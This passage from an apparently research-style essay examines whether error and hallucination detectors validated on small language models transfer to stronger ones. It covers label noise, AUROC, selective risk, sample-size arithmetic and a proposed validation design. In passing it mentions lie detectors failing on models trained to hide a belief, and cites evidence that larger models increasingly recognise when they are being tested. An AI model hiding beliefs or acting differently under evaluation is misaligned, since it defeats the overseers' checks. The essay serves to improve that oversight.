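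Labels that are good enough for a weak model may be useless for a strong one. Suppose the software recognises every wrong answer but also marks 2% of right answers as wrong, and the detector's true AUROC is 0.90. With 200 errors in 500 answers, only 6 right answers get the wrong label, and the measured AUROC is about 0.89. With 100 errors in 10,000 answers, 198 right answers get the wrong label. They outnumber the real errors two to one, and the detector can't separate them from other right answers. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, the measured AUROC falls to

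$$\frac{100}{298}\times 0.90 + \frac{198}{298}\times 0.50 \approx 0.63.$$

A team could easily conclude that detection had failed on the stronger model when only the labels had.

### Cutoffs, rankings and false alarms

Even if the labels are good and the detector works on a small model, its cutoff may fail on another model, as the lie detectors' cutoffs did on models trained to hide a belief. The false-alarm rate may not carry over either, because it depends on the scores the detector gives the new model's correct answers.

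The choice of method is also uncertain, since detector rankings changed between model sizes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* also reports a reversal between two small models. On trivia questions, semantic entropy beat a correctness probe on Llama-3.2-3B (0.884 to 0.813) but lost to it on Qwen3-4B (0.844 to 0.888).

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty. Of the 146 that tried to predict whether answers were correct, 81 reported only measures of ranking, such as AUROC, so they provide no direct evidence that any particular cutoff achieves what a user needs.

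Selective prediction is closer to actual use. The system answers if its risk score is below a cutoff and otherwise declines. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cutoff shows how much coverage a user loses in exchange for a lower error rate.

Measuring the error rate among accepted answers can reveal failures that AUROC hides. Suppose 60% of a model's answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and a fifth of those are wrong. Even the strictest cutoff accepts all the zero-entropy answers, so the error rate can't go below 20%, however well the method ranks the rest. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports such a minimum for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores, the model couldn't reach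 a 15% error rate without declining to answer nearly every question. Adding a correctness probe lowered the minimum error rate.

The same paper tested whether a cutoff tuned to a target error rate achieves that target on new questions. Its targets ran from 5% to 30%, because models of 3 to 8 billion parameters could not meet stricter ones. A frontier model that is wrong on 5% of questions already meets the strictest of these targets without a detector. Its users would want an error rate of 1% or less. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a team would have to check about 300 accepted answers, even if it found no errors.

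Comparing models of different accuracy needs some care. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) equals the model's error rate if the detector ranks answers at random, so a useless detector scores 0.40 on a weak model and 0.05 on a strong one, where lower looks better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses a version that corrects for this:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{\star}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{rand}} - \text{AURC}^{\star}}$$

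Here $\text{AURC}^{\star}$ comes from a perfect ranking and $\text{AURC}_{\text{rand}}$ from a random one, so 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. The prediction rejection ratio makes a similar correction, but 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the paper's comparison of a token-probability score with a modified version, the modified version had the better rejection ratio on all ten sets of function calls, but AUROC differed only slightly and was higher for the modified version on some sets and for the original on others.

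Corrected measures are appropriate for testing whether a signal transfers, but users also care how many errors reach them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) therefore reports the rejection ratio alongside a measure that includes the model's accuracy.

### How many labelled outputs a test needs

Better models also make detectors harder to measure. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out how uncertain a measured AUROC is. They were writing for radiologists comparing scans, but the arithmetic is the same. For a true AUROC of $\theta$, with $n_A$ wrong answers and $n_N$ right ones, the standard error is

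$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_A-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_N-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_A\,n_N}}$$

with

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random wrong answers both score above a random right answer, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random wrong answer scores above two random right ones. The simple expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular shape for the score distribution, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes made little difference.

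For $\theta = 0.80$, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

| Outputs | Error rate | Wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 200 | ±0.041 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | ±0.074 |
| 3,300 | 5% | 165 | ±0.041 |
| 16,000 | 1% | 160 | ±0.041 |
| 69,000 | 1% | 690 | ±0.020 |

The second test has ten times as many outputs as the first but is much less precise. When errors are rare, the standard error is roughly $0.27/\sqrt{n_A}$, so extra right answers hardly help. At an error rate of 1%, matching the precision of the 500-output test takes about 16,000 outputs. Checking them by hand at two minutes each would take over 500 hours.

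Across 40 test systems from drug research, *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that the formula agreed closely with a method that uses the full set of scores. The largest disagreements were in the systems with only 8 and 16 positive cases. The formula may be less reliable for hallucination detection because it assumes few ties, and semantic entropy gives many answers exactly the same score.

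Telling two detectors apart takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85 requires 463 wrong and 463 right answers per detector. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the extra right answers reduce the number of wrong answers needed to about 340, but collecting that many takes about 34,000 outputs per detector. These figures assume that each detector scores a separate sample. Running both on the same outputs and comparing them answer by answer would require fewer outputs.

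A team could get more errors by asking harder questions. The higher error rate wouldn't itself change AUROC, but the model may make different kinds of mistakes on hard questions than in ordinary use. AUROC would then be a precise estimate of how well the signal detects mistakes on hard questions, which may differ from how well it detects ordinary ones.

### A validation that could carry over

Evidence from cheap models would be more useful if researchers designed their studies around the ways transfer can fail. They could start by testing at least four sizes from one model family, so that differences between developers' data and designs aren't mistaken for an effect of size. Each model should write its own answers, since a direction fitted to prepared statements can perform no better than chance on generated text. These studies mainly require computing time, which is modest up to 70 billion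 parameters.

Testing both the base and post-trained versions at every size would separate the effect of size from that of post-training. This would double the number of runs, and it is impossible for models whose developers release only the post-trained version.

The researchers should keep the largest model out of the analysis until they have written down a prediction for it, so that they can't choose a trend after seeing the results. They might predict that a probe will score between 0.84 and 0.88 and beat semantic entropy. To confirm a prediction that narrow, they would need enough labelled examples to measure the score more accurately than ±0.04. Wu and Wei predicted probe scores one size up within a model family, but a jump from 8 to 70 billion parameters would be a harder test and closer to what a frontier team needs. The test should also include ordinary user requests, because larger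 models may be better at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found this pattern across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Reporting results by type of error would show whether a change in the overall score comes from the detector or from a different mix of errors. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases of a question are enough to sort errors reliably into those that some rewording corrects, those that persist across rewordings, and those where the model expresses uncertainty when given the option. Only questions the model answered wrongly need paraphrasing, so sorting 160 errors would take about 1,600 extra answers.

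Finding enough persistent errors is harder. In the two models tested, these made up 36% of wrong answers when the instructions asked only for an answer. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%. Uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the errors that remained, although results varied widely between the seven methods. If the share were also 4% in a model with a 1% error rate, collecting 160 persistent errors would take 400,000 outputs. The share may well be higher in a frontier model, which would reduce the number of outputs needed, but nobody can know without testing one.

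To test whether a cutoff transfers, the team would set it on the smaller models and apply it unchanged to the largest. The false-alarm rate is easy to measure because right answers are plentiful. With 5,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 1% has an interval of about ±0.3 percentage points. A rough estimate needs hardly any labels. For example, if the model is wrong 1% of the time and the detector flags 10% of all outputs, it flags between 9.1% and 10.1% of the right ones. The share of errors caught is much harder to measure because errors are rare. If the detector catches 40 of 50 errors, the interval is about ±11 percentage points.

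Finally, the team should re-fit the detector on the target model and compare it with the original detector. If only the re-fitted one works, the signal exists in the target model but the old weights or cutoff don't apply. If both fail, the signal may be missing, or there may be too few labels to find it. Re-fitting a probe includes choosing the layer again, since Lee and colleagues found that the best layer ranged from 12 to 18 across three models of similar size.

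Re-fitting a probe needs labelled errors for training as well as a separate set for testing, so it adds to the labelling work where errors are rarest. Correct answers alone are unlikely to be enough for training. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in an idealised setting, that detection from correct examples alone is as hard as a classic problem in learning theory that is usually unsolvable, while labelled errors make it possible. The proof doesn't establish how many errors a real detector needs. Only the developer of a closed model can re-fit a probe on it, so outsiders would have to rely on the developer's figures.
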